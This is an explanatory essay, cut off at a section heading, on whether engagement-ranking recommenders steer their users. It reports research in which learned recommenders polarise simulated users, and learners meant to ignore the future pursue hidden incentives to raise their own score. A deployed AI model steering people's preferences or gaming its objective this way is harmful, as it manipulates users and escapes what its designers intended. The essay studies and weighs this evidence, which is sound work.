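# Do engagement-optimising recommendation systems become self-directing, and how can automated selection be told from human editorial control?

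## How a feed is ranked, and three meanings of "self-directing"

A recommendation system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders items for each user from a large pool. Amazon ran the first widely known one in the late 1990s to suggest products, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies adopted the technique only in the 2010s, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recounts in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Recommenders now choose and order most of what people see on Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X.

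The operator of a recommender is the company that builds and runs it, and can change it. Operators mostly rank posts by how likely each user is to respond to them. The responses they record (clicks, likes, replies, shares, watch time) are collectively called engagement. An operator may care about advertising revenue, or whether people will still be glad of the app in a year, but the software can't use either aim directly to choose which post to show a particular person now. Engagement is more practical because the software can record how a user reacts to each post within seconds.

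People disagree about who or what steers such a feed, and three answers recur. The first is that the system steers, because software rewarded for engagement will push people in directions that nobody chose. The second is that the operator steers, because a company sets the aims and rules of its feed and can change them when it likes. The third is that the users steer, because the feed mostly gives them back what they already follow, click and watch. Narayanan thinks the choice between blaming the algorithm and blaming the users is a false one, because he sees many of the familiar problems of social media as arising from the two acting on each other. He may well be right, but that leaves open how much each contributes, and going further requires knowing what happens when somebody opens an app.

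### One request from start to finish

Explore, for example, is the part of Instagram where people go to discover something new. Hundreds of millions of people visit it every day, and Instagram's owner, Meta (2023), has described how it works in an engineering post.

Instagram holds billions of posts, far too many to score while a user waits, so it first gathers a small pool of candidates. Some candidates come from simple rules, such as whatever is trending. Others come from a pair of neural networks called a "two tower" model. One network turns what Instagram knows about a user into a list of numbers, the other does the same for each post, and training makes the two lists more similar where the user has engaged with the post. The system then picks the posts whose numbers are closest to the user's. This stage yields up to 1,500 posts, according to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, one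 of the public descriptions that the company calls system cards. Google's *Recommendation systems overview* describes YouTube's equivalent as reducing billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. When Facebook ranks posts from a user's own connections, it starts with a much smaller pool, the posts of friends, groups and followed pages. A lightweight model keeps about 500 of these, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*.

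The system next predicts how the user will respond to each post. On Explore, a quick model cuts the 1,500 posts to 100. For each of those, a slower, more accurate model separately estimates the probability that the user will like the post, save it, comment on it, follow its author, watch more than 95% of the video, give up on it within three seconds, or tap "Not Interested". Meta reports that Facebook's Feed uses more than 100 prediction models, including one that draws on surveys to predict whether the user would find the post worth their time. The models base their predictions on how similar users responded to similar posts, and the best evidence that two users are similar is that they have engaged with the same things.

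The predictions are less accurate than their reputation suggests. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok the figure is only a little over 5%. Narayanan argues that recommenders are powerful in aggregate because they are good at spotting what will appeal to a very large number of people and at matching niche material to the few who might want it.

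To put the posts in order, the system has to turn many predictions into one number. It does so with a weighted sum:

score = sum over all actions of (weight × predicted probability)

Each action's weight determines how much it counts. Suppose that only likes and replies count, and that the system must choose which of two posts to put at the top of the feed.

| | P(like) | P(reply) | Score if a like counts 1 and a reply 5 | Score if each counts 1 |
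|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29 | 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09 |

B wins with the first pair of weights and A wins with the second. The posts, the user and the predictions are the same in both cases. Only the weight on a reply differs, and the order flips once that weight passes 1.5. Weights can also be negative, as Explore's is for the prediction that a user will ask to see less of something. If B had a 0.02 chance of that response, at a weight of minus 10, its winning score would fall from 0.29 to 0.09 and A would rank first.

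Real weights can be lopsided. When Facebook began ranking by "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, it counted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like. According to a file that NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics discusses, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets in Twitter's 2023 formula, and a reply that the tweet's author answered counted as much as 75 retweets. Twitter, now called X, has since published code that uses the same kind of weighted sum (X, 2026).

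Platforms filter posts both before and after scoring them. Facebook leaves out posts flagged under its Community Standards before it scores anything. After scoring, Explore removes or lowers posts that its models rate as potentially harmful, and it can apply a rule against showing the same author several times in a row. Without such a rule, a person who liked one prolific poster would see little else. After scoring, Facebook also adds recommended posts from strangers and, finally, advertisements.

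As a user scrolls, the system records what she does and doesn't do, and the models learn from that record. Explore's engineers can retrain their models every hour. Narayanan calculates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years generates a record of their behaviour on more than half a million videos.

### What people decide and what the model learns

The operator's staff decide the objective, the weights, the content standards, the filters, the exceptions, and whether to launch a change. Arguments about who controls a feed often depend on these decisions.

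The objective is the quantity that the operator trains or tunes the recommender to increase. Until 2012, YouTube's objective was the rate at which people clicked. Misleading and sexualised thumbnails spread widely, and the company switched to expected watch time, under which a video that the viewer abandons after a minute counts for one minute. *Scoring*, a lesson in Google's machine-learning course, compares machine learning to "a mischievous genie" that will learn whatever objective it is given, so whoever chooses the objective should be careful.

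Weights on actions differ from a model's learned parameters, which are internal numbers that training adjusts and no person picks. Engineers can set the weights on actions by hand or use an automatic search. Meta describes using such a search for many of the Explore system's hundreds of tunable settings. Engineers specify which settings to tune, a goal metric, and how much other metrics may worsen. The search then tries values on live traffic, sometimes for more than a month. Engineers using this method choose the goal by which the search judges the weights, rather than the weights themselves.

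Content standards are an operator's rules on what may appear or be promoted, regardless of predicted engagement. People write these rules, and models do much of the enforcement: Meta removes or demotes posts that its systems predict to be objectionable under its rules. Filters handle simpler matters, such as duplicates and repeated authors. Exceptions favour particular accounts or relationships. Twitter's 2023 code boosted paying subscribers, and Facebook's 2018 formula adjusted each score by the user's closeness to the poster, which looks like a deliberate preference for friends and family, even if it meant some loss of short-term engagement.

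Finally, somebody has to approve the change. Operators usually run an A/B test first, in which a random group of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one. In early 2021 Facebook tested a model that demoted posts like those users had called "bad for the world" in surveys. The model suppressed objectionable content but also made people open the app less often, and Facebook launched a weaker version instead.

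Users can influence their own feeds by following, hiding, snoozing, or asking for more or less of something. On Facebook they can also switch to a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that in October 2026 Facebook added a chatbot that lets users name interests to add or remove.

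The model learns everything else from data. In 2010 Facebook's formula, EdgeRank, still contained its engineers' estimates of how engaging photos were compared with text. A learned model doesn't need such estimates, and may find that one user responds to photos and another to events. Some of the patterns that models find have no name. A technique called matrix factorisation, which did very well in a film-prediction contest that Netflix opened in 2006, starts with only a grid of users and ratings and recovers hidden attributes that resemble genres. Black users of Netflix later complained that the service was choosing thumbnails to match their race. Netflix replied that it did not ask users their race. This is consistent with the complaint, because a model can reconstruct something close to race from viewing history alone.

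Narayanan thinks ranking models mostly rely on patterns in behaviour, not on psychologists' knowledge of human weakness. Psychologists do help to design the app's interface. The models have no common sense, which is why users see advertisements featuring earwax and toenail fungus. If one person in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the software counts a success, and the disgust of the other 999 is not recorded.

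### Predicting the next response, planning ahead, and loops

The pipeline described so far does next-action prediction. It predicts how a user will respond to a post now, and it optimises over a short horizon. A reinforcement learning system instead learns which actions bring the most reward over time, so a choice can earn credit for what happens later. Suppose one video should yield ten minutes of viewing today and nothing afterwards, while another should yield eight minutes today and five tomorrow. A short-horizon recommender picks the first, and a long-horizon one picks the second because it yields thirteen minutes in total. The longer horizon can range from the rest of a session to several months.

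Feedback loops can form without any planning. A recommender learns from responses to posts that it selected itself, so its past choices bias its evidence. Suppose someone taps a cooking video mainly because it is at the top of the screen. The system records an interest in cooking, the next feed contains more of it, and more taps follow. Engineers try to correct for this bias towards the top of the screen, for instance by scoring every candidate as though it held the first position. Feedback also affects which posts get made. A post that is 10% more engaging than another may end up with a hundred times the reach as the advantage compounds, and creators see what does well and make more of it.

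So a feed can drift a long way from where a user began, even though no part of the software predicts anything beyond the next tap. Drift alone is weak evidence of whether a recommender is "self-directing", which people use in at least three senses.

### Three senses of "self-directing"

In the weakest sense, a recommender is self-directing if it runs without a person approving each choice, as a spam filter does. There is plenty of evidence that recommenders work this way, and few people dispute it. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* states that the software "automatically determines" which suggested posts appear and in what order. No company could employ enough people to make these choices by hand.

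This sense of "self-directing" has become more interesting because automation has begun to make decisions about the recommender itself that engineers used to make. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents at YouTube that propose changes to the ranking model, write the code, train the result and test it on live traffic. Engineers need only supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics. The agents run about a hundred experiments a week, compared with one to ten under the human workflow, and on average their improvements beat 64% of the previous six months' manual launches on a YouTube-wide metric. In one case, an agent rewrote the reward, the definition of success from which the ranking model learns, by adding a signal for whether the user is actively engaging with the site.

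This passes a human decision to software only in part, because the agents' instructions rank the top-level metrics by importance and limit the damage a change may do to other metrics, and an agent's new reward survives only if it improves the top-level metrics. The gains were also small; the rewritten reward improved the YouTube-wide metric by 0.05%. Other operators involve people more closely. Meta (2026) has an agent that runs experiments on its ad-ranking models, but engineers approve the plan and computing budget beforehand and have the final say. *AgentX* (2026) describes a similar loop for an industrial recommender, from the first idea to the live test, and reports a tenfold rise in the rate of experiments. *AutoRSE* (2026), however, finds that agents improve recommenders mostly through engineering refinements and rarely change the core algorithm. Self-direction in this first sense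 is therefore a matter of degree, which can be measured by listing the decisions above and checking which still pass through a person.

The second sense concerns incentives. A recommender has an incentive to steer if changing the user raises the system's score under its objective, for example by making the person easier to predict or to keep watching. This can be true even if nobody intended it and the software has nothing like a wish. Showing it would take evidence about both design and behaviour. The design evidence would establish whether the objective gives credit for responses that come after the user has changed. The behavioural evidence would come from tests in which the trained system selects certain items because of the change they cause, and stops selecting them once that change no longer raises its score. Preference shift, meaning a change in what a user wants or believes that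 the recommender's choices caused, is not sufficient evidence by itself, because feedback loops can produce it without such an incentive, and newspapers can also change what their readers want or believe.

In the third sense, a recommender is self-directing if its operator cannot foresee or correct what it does. The best-documented candidate is Facebook's 2018 change, which was meant to favour posts from friends and family over those from media and brands. In 2019 the company found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the weight on reshares from 30 times that of a like to 1.5 times. But the weight on comments stayed high, and divisive posts reliably attract comments, so Narayanan suspects that this fix backfired too. He acknowledges that nobody can be sure without more internal documents. He thinks engineers have "very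 little" control over the effects of their algorithms.

The third sense concerns the effects of the software, which Facebook could not fully control even though it controlled the software itself. It could change the ranking by changing a number, but it could not predict how two billion people and a great many publishers would respond. Similarly, a city can own all its roads and still find that a new one slows traffic overall. Evidence for the third sense would therefore be a record of what an operator expected from a change, what followed, and whether its attempts at repair worked. Part of that record may be impossible to collect. An A/B test compares people who got a change with people who did not, but if a feed damages elections or public health, both groups are affected, so comparing them would not reveal the damage.

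A system can be self-directing in one of these senses but not another. One that predicts only the next click is self-directing in the first sense and has no incentive to steer users, yet its effects may still surprise everyone who built it. If an operator found an incentive to steer in a system's objective and removed it, the third description would not fit.

### What editorial control means

Editorial control, in its basic sense, means that people decide what to publish, or how prominently, by judging the content, and that they answer for the result. A newspaper editor exercises it by reading a story and moving it to the front page. An engineer who raises the weight on replies from 1 to 5 makes a human decision that may change the prominence of millions of posts, but has not judged any of them. People arguing about feeds often confuse these two kinds of decision.

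Content standards fall between automated selection and human editorial control. People at the operator decide that a category of post should be demoted, and software then finds the posts that belong to it. Facebook's list of things to demote has grown long over the years. Narayanan still distinguishes this from traditional media, because demoting some material "is not the same as having a thesis" about what ought to thrive, and Facebook's engineers preferred to answer that question from data. They even surveyed users to find out which posts were "bad for the world".

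Software can now also assess the item itself, which is part of an editor's job. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* lists among its predictions how informative a post is, and the signal for that prediction comes entirely from a large language model's assessment of the post's quality. Unlike a click prediction, this assessment is a judgment of content, and no person makes it.

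## The case that optimising engagement teaches a system to steer its users

The best-known version of this argument comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the textbook most students learn AI from. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that software trained to maximise clicks can get more of them by changing people's preferences, so that their clicks become easier to predict, than by showing people more of what they already like. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. If so, the software could push people towards the extremes without containing any representation of politics.

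Russell described the mechanism more fully on a World Economic Forum podcast. The software represents a person as a click history, perhaps the last thousand items it showed them and whether they clicked on each. Training adjusts a policy, which is a rule that uses this history to pick the next item, to raise the long-term click rate. Some sequences of items turn people into heavier clickers, and training favours policies that show those sequences because they get more clicks. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, and Russell is willing to assume that nobody did.

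Predictable users raise the score only if their clicks concentrate on material that the recommender can easily supply. A user who reliably ignores everything is perfectly predictable but worth nothing to the operator.

The book then blames this process for the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO. Russell was more careful on the podcast, where he said that the companies hold the data that would settle the matter, that the outside evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, and that his claim about learned manipulation rests on mathematical models. That claim therefore depends heavily on what the models assume.

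### When changing someone pays

In an invented example, a balanced item gets a steady 0.5 clicks a day from one user. A partisan item gets 0.3 on each of the first two days it is shown, but by then the user has come to like it, and it gets 0.8 a day afterwards. Over ten days, the balanced item gets 5.0 clicks and the partisan item gets 0.3 + 0.3 + (8 × 0.8) = 7.0.

A recommender that maximises clicks over one day shows the balanced item, because 0.5 is higher than 0.3, and it makes the same choice every morning. One that maximises total clicks over three days also shows the balanced item, which gets 1.5 clicks to the partisan item's 1.4. Over four days or more, the partisan item gets more clicks.

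Reinforcement learning systems often have no fixed last day. They use a discount factor, here called g, which is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a click tomorrow is worth compared with a click today. With an endless horizon, the two totals are:

balanced = 0.5 / (1 − g)

partisan = 0.3 + 0.3g + 0.8g² / (1 − g)

Multiplying both by (1 − g) shows that the partisan item wins when 0.3(1 − g²) + 0.8g² is greater than 0.5. This simplifies to g² > 0.4, so steering is the better strategy when g is above about 0.63. That threshold is low, because at that value a click a week from now is worth only about 4% of a click today.

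The long-horizon recommender gives up 0.2 clicks on each of the first two days to gain 0.3 on every later day. If the user's taste never changed, the partisan item would stay at 0.3 and would not be worth showing over any horizon. The recommender accepts the early loss only because the user's taste changes, so its behaviour shows an incentive to steer.

### Incentives that training can hide or expose

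Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that optimising only the next response is a less reliable remedy than the example suggests. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in the mix of inputs it receives, as when a recommender changes its own audience. A system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by acquiring an audience that is easier to predict, either because users' interests change or because the users who are hard to predict leave.

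Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" when a behaviour would raise the score, and "pursued" when the learner behaves that way. A present incentive is "revealed" if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "hidden" if it would not. In the invented case, the incentive to show the partisan item is present whichever recommender the operator uses, because total clicks would rise, but it is hidden when the recommender looks only one day ahead.

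The researchers built two very small tests to find out what might expose a hidden incentive. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. A learner that keeps guessing high is giving up accuracy now for an easier task later. The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting immediately earns half a point more than cooperating but loses a full point in the next round. The researchers set the learner's discount factor to zero, so it ought to defect every time.

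Learners with ordinary training almost always behaved as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of these learners failed the tests, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. The measure of success had not changed, but the outer loop compared learners after their earlier moves had had time to affect their results, so it kept those whose moves had lowered their scores at first but raised them later.

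Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action brings, failed in three out of five runs even with no outer loop. In those runs it cooperated 80–90% of the time despite a discount factor of zero. This happened because the algorithm usually repeated its last move, so a cooperative move usually followed another one and was credited with the reward that the earlier one had earned.

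Recommender companies also have outer loops, in which engineers retrain models, tune settings and keep the version that does best. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this cycle might favour long-term manipulation even where each model optimises only a short-term metric. Meta's automatic search over Explore's settings can last more than a month, which may be long enough for a change in users' habits to affect the goal metric. If so, the search could select settings that change users, though this isn't evidence that any search has done so.

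Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which seeing an article raises a user's interest in similar articles, and users who like what they see come back more often. Adding population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the make-up of the audience change faster. For the same level of accuracy, it caused more change among learners with more than 60% accuracy and less among weaker learners. The researchers point out that shift happens in this environment "by construction", but changing the training method increased it even though the measure of success stayed the same.

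A proposed fix called context swapping rotates learners through copies of the environment, so that none stays in one copy long enough to benefit from its earlier actions there. It brought the behaviour close to normal levels in the two small tests, but it did not work well in the news recommender.

### A simulated recommender that polarises people

The learners in those tests were supposed to ignore the future, but *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) studies recommenders that are meant to take it into account. The paper begins with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A simple version has three kinds of node: the recommendation, the system's record of the user's behaviour, and the reward.

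They argue that this leaves something out. Suppose Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, whereas Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a fourth kind of node for what the user is really interested in, which the system cannot observe. Once that node is there, a recommendation can lead to reward by two routes:

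recommendation → record of clicks → reward

recommendation → user's interests → later record of clicks → later reward

The designers intended the first route, but the second could reward the system for changing the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if influencing the user's interests would raise the expected reward. They say a system "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. In the invented case above, the long-horizon recommender meets this definition on the first day.

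To see whether an ordinary algorithm would do this, they simulated a political feed with left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. Each user receives 30 recommendations, and each click earns one point. The five users start with these chances of clicking:

| Simulated user | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
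| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The simulation has one rule for how users change. Showing left-wing or right-wing users a post from the opposing side tends to raise their chance of clicking on posts from their own side, up to a maximum of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this loosely on research that found exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. They trained a Q-learning system with a discount factor of 0.999, then ran it 10,000 times with each user.

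With left-wing users, the system tested responses to left-wing and centrist posts for roughly the first quarter of the session. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It used the same strategy on users with different starting preferences who were not part of its training.

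The strong-left user shows why showing right-wing posts first can increase total clicks. This user would normally click on about 6 of fifteen left-wing posts, but would click on about 11 if the right-wing posts had already pushed the user all the way to the maximum.

The centrist is the most informative of the five users. The rule about opposing posts does not apply to centrists, so no post could change this user, and the system just recommended what they already liked. The software and the reward were the same for all five users, but the system steered only users it could change.

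Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their system with a crude alternative that recommends at random for the first ten posts and then sticks with whichever source has done best. The alternative earned similar rewards, which complicates the argument. They find this worrying, because training kept producing the manipulative policy even though a less manipulative one was about as good. The result could also reassure an operator, who might be able to give up steering without losing much reward. The comparison is imperfect, because about a third of the crude system's random posts would come from the opposing side and polarise the user by accident.

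### Estimating the shift before launch

Ideally, an operator would find out what a recommender does to people before releasing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this.

Their method trains a model on logs of what past recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The model estimates a user's current preferences and uses that estimate to predict the user's next choice. Engineers can then test a new recommender on the model instead of a real user. They let the recommender make a selection, have the model predict the choice, add that choice to the history and repeat. This gives an estimate of where the user's preferences would end up.

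To judge whether the change is bad, Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they are prepared to trust, and treat large departures from these as suspect. They do this without trying to define good and bad changes. The crudest safe shift is no change at all. Another is the "natural" shift, which ideally means how people's preferences would change if they could see everything on offer and choose freely. Nobody chooses under those conditions, so the researchers approximate the natural shift with a recommender that picks items at random. To measure the departure, they take the items that the user chose under the new recommender and ask how much the user would have valued them with the preferences that the safe shift would have produced.

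They can also put these values into the training objective, so that a recommender is rewarded for recommending items the user would have liked anyway. They tested this on simulated users whose choices become less random in certain regions of preference space, which makes the users easier to satisfy there. This is close to the mechanism Russell describes. The table gives average totals per user.

| | Short horizon | Long horizon | Short horizon, penalised | Long horizon, penalised |
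|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.7 | 7.5 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| Value by initial preferences | 2.0 | −0.1 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Value by natural preferences | 2.0 | −1.1 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Sum | 9.7 | 6.3 | 12.9 | 16.1 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by serving items that had slightly negative value under users' original preferences. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to the safe shifts. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it seems larger than that to me, since a fall from 7.5 to 5.3 is about 30%. Few companies would willingly accept that. The penalised long-horizon system even got less engagement than the plain short-horizon one, so an operator willing to lose that much could have used the short-horizon system instead. That would have protected users less well, however, because the short-horizon system shifted their preferences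 too.

Those figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers used the model learned from logs instead, it overestimated the sum for the unpenalised system (8.9 against a true 6.3) but still ranked the penalised one higher. The choice of safe shift is harder to defend. As Carroll, Chan and colleagues later acknowledged, people left to themselves might also become more polarised, and it is far from obvious what having no recommender means. It could mean random posts, a chronological feed, a competitor's app or no app at all.

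### Which part is the agent

A trained ranking model is a fixed function from histories to scores, so it may seem odd to say it has a strategy. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) helps by defining agents as systems that "would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world" differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, since it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

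Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on where one draws its boundary. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning and conclude that the training process is an agent but the resulting policy generally isn't, because it stops adapting when training ends.

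Under this definition, a recommender's ranking model at any given moment is not an agent, because it would keep recommending partisan posts until it was retrained, even if they stopped affecting people. The agent is the larger loop of model, logged responses and retraining. This loop includes the objective that the operator chose, so calling it an agent does not leave out the operator's role.

Kenton and colleagues use the definition to question a proposed safeguard. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. The causal diagram of this design shows no route through the user's changed opinions, but the route remains if engineers fitted the click model to past data, as is common. Those data already reflect how people changed after seeing recommendations, so if people had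 reacted differently, the predictions and the recommendations would be different too. Kasirzadeh and Evans object on practical grounds that if a user becomes interested in politics on their own, a system tied to an old model of them will keep withholding political posts.

The definition may be too broad. A short-horizon recommender that retrains every hour will also change its recommendations when people start to react differently, because its click data have changed. But it never accepts fewer clicks today in order to change a user. Adaptation is therefore weaker evidence of steering than the short-term loss in the invented case.

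### Drift without an incentive

A short-horizon recommender can still change its users' tastes a great deal. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues at Harvard and Facebook analyse a system that only fits its users' current tastes. It scores each item for each user with matrix factorisation, the technique from the Netflix contest. A positive score means the user will probably like the item. Items with higher scores appear more often, and the system updates its estimate of the user's tastes after each response.

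The researchers assume that users drift, in that they are always slightly keener on items with positive scores than the system predicts, and slightly less keen on items with negative ones. For example, a score of 1 corresponds to a predicted 73% chance of a like, but with the sensitivity the researchers use in many of their simulations, the real chance is about 85%. Because the prediction was too low, the system raises the score. The user's real chance of liking the item then rises above the new prediction, and the system raises the score again.

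Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the only equilibrium of this process is a user with no preferences, and that anyone who starts with even a slight leaning moves steadily away from it. In their simulations, the chance that a user liked an item approached 1 for items with positive scores and 0 for the rest. The system found the content a user leaned towards even when it made up only 0.1% of what was available.

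No part of this system is designed to benefit from the drift in the user's tastes. It updates its numbers to match what the user just did, and would do the same for a user whose tastes never changed.

Facebook's own test suggests that the drift can work against the operator. Researchers identified people whose video recommendations had averaged more than 25% borderline nudity for a week. For about 37,000 of them, they cut the scores of such videos to a tenth of their original value, and they left the scores unchanged for a similar group. Over three weeks, the first group saw progressively less of this material, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. A system that was skilfully steering people towards engagement would already have made that gain. However, the test did not measure whether people's tastes had changed.

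Short-horizon systems still have an incentive to exploit people in a cruder way, because an enraging post or a misleading headline can win the next click without changing anyone's preferences. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that platforms have had to demote angry posts and clickbait, which is consistent with their ranking models having learned to favour them. Some platforms began to consider longer horizons partly to get rid of clickbait. That would be unfortunate if it replaced an obvious trick with a slow change in users' preferences, which is much harder to detect.

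### Does manipulation require intention?

People who make Russell's argument often call the result manipulation, a word that normally implies intent. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, observes that the standard philosophical accounts of manipulation require an intention or similar attitude, and he thinks they have good grounds. Suppose a woman has spent the evening looking at photos of her friends at parties and feels bad about staying in, and another friend happens to message her to suggest a concert. Her mood may distort her decision, but few people would call the message manipulative, because the friend didn't know how she felt.

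Now suppose a feed shows her the same photos followed by an advertisement for concert tickets, because that sequence gets clicks from people like her. It is hard to find anyone who intended this. The company wants revenue, but that is not the same as wanting to exploit her insecurity, and it may be that no employee foresaw the sequence. Whether an algorithm can intend anything is highly controversial.

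Graff discusses a proposal by Pepp and colleagues to judge manipulation by what explains an influence, rather than by what anyone intended. On their account, an influence is manipulative only if its tendency to have that effect on people helps explain why it happens. The friend would have sent the message regardless of its effect, but the feed shows the photos before the advertisement because of what the combination does to people like her. This is close to the test of user tampering, which is whether the recommendation would be the same if it had no effect on the user's preferences. Carroll, Chan and colleagues also use "intent" functionally, for systems that can be understood as planning how their behaviour will affect an objective. They stress that this implies nothing about minds and does not absolve the designers.

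Graff himself prefers to leave manipulation aside. It is often impossible to explain what deep neural networks do, and he doesn't think that should excuse a company from blame. He asks whether the influence predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and whether the company could have refrained from it, so he treats the wrong as a kind of negligence.

Manipulation requires intention on the standard accounts, so a recommender may well not qualify as manipulative. The case that recommenders learn to steer users depends very little on whether we call it manipulation, because the tests for an incentive to steer don't involve anyone's intentions. Graff's standard seems more useful for assigning blame, because it applies to the operator even if nobody can say what the model was doing.

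### Were the simulated users built to be steered?

The obvious objection to all these simulations is that their designers built in the result, so it is hardly surprising that software searching for reward found it. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule that polarises their users. Carroll and colleagues admit that they chose a set-up in which a reinforcement learning system would act on its incentive to manipulate. Kalimeris and colleagues assumed that users drift and then proved that they drift a long way.

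*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related objection to Russell. Its author accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubts that existing ones do, because changing people is hard. Any gain from making users more predictable might be lost in noise, or be tiny compared with the gain from showing them what they already like. The author also distinguishes changing what people want from telling them about something new. For example, someone who discovers a YouTube channel may click on its later videos even though what they want hasn't changed.

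That last distinction affects how alarmed to be but not the incentive, because the later clicks raise the score either way. The point about noise is stronger, and the invented case can test it. Suppose that two showings raise the partisan item to 0.52 clicks a day rather than 0.8. Steering then takes 22 days to break even. The difference between 0.50 and 0.52 is also practically impossible to see in one person's behaviour, since telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly 5,000 daily observations of each item. But 10,000 users can supply those observations in a day. Operators do act on effects this small. The reward that an AI agent rewrote at YouTube improved the site's metric by only 0.05%. Noise therefore protects people only to the extent that they change in different ways. If many of them change in the same way, an operator's system can learn from all of them at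 once.

The reply to the broader objection is that the simulations test the software, and the simulated users supply a pattern for it to find. Nobody programmed the Q-learning system to polarise users or to leave centrists alone. It learned to do both from clicks, including the detour through posts that users disliked. Krueger and colleagues also got a result that their set-up did not guarantee, since learners designed to ignore future rewards sometimes behaved as if they were optimising for them. Together these experiments make a good case that if showing people certain things makes them click more later, and training gives credit for those later clicks, ordinary algorithms can discover this without being programmed to.

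The objection does defeat any attempt to infer real effects from the simulations. The programmers chose the 0.75 ceiling and the speed of polarisation, and different choices would give a system nothing to gain from steering. Only field experiments can show how much real people change when their feeds do, and whether a system is credited for later clicks depends on how operators use reinforcement learning in live products. Russell's claim about what feeds have already done to politics needs evidence on both points.

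## The case that the feed remains a tool of the company that runs it

Even if a recommender learned to steer its users, somebody at the company would still have chosen the objective that rewarded steering and approved the launch, and could still switch the system off. People who regard the feed as a tool think that calling algorithms self-directing overlooks these decisions. They can also point to cases in which a few identifiable people changed what millions of others saw.

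Much of the technical argument comes from Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He compares recommenders to cars and smartphones, whose makers keep many details secret even though anyone can learn how the products work. Most platforms use similar methods, which their engineers discuss at conferences and in research papers. Narayanan therefore rejects the description of the algorithm as a "secret sauce", and thinks companies could tell the public much more without helping their competitors. In his view, much of what matters to users depends on engineering choices.

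In *Algorithms Don't Make the Rules*, de Seta and Friedman (2025) argue that companies benefit when the choices behind a feed seem mysterious. If people think of the algorithm as a capricious god, they are less likely to ask which executive wanted the feed to work that way. Jack Dorsey, Twitter's co-founder and former chief executive, has said that algorithms are "programming us", a remark that de Seta and Friedman think should alarm people. They compare an algorithm to the steps for baking a cake, which somebody has to write. The comparison suits hand-set weights and filters better than a model's learned parameters, which nobody writes, although people do decide what the training will reward. De Seta and Friedman also make the much stronger claim that companies know very well what effects their algorithms are likely to have.

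*Humble tools of divine intervention*, a commentary from the Institute for Information Law in Amsterdam, goes further. It responds to Gandini, Keeling and Reviglio, who describe an interplay between algorithmic systems and users. The commentary instead describes a relationship between the people who design, operate and use the algorithms and the people whom the algorithms control. It argues that we must assume the owners use these tools for their own benefit. That assumption needs checking against what owners have done, and three well-documented changes of control or ranking make this possible.

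### Facebook's points for comments and anger

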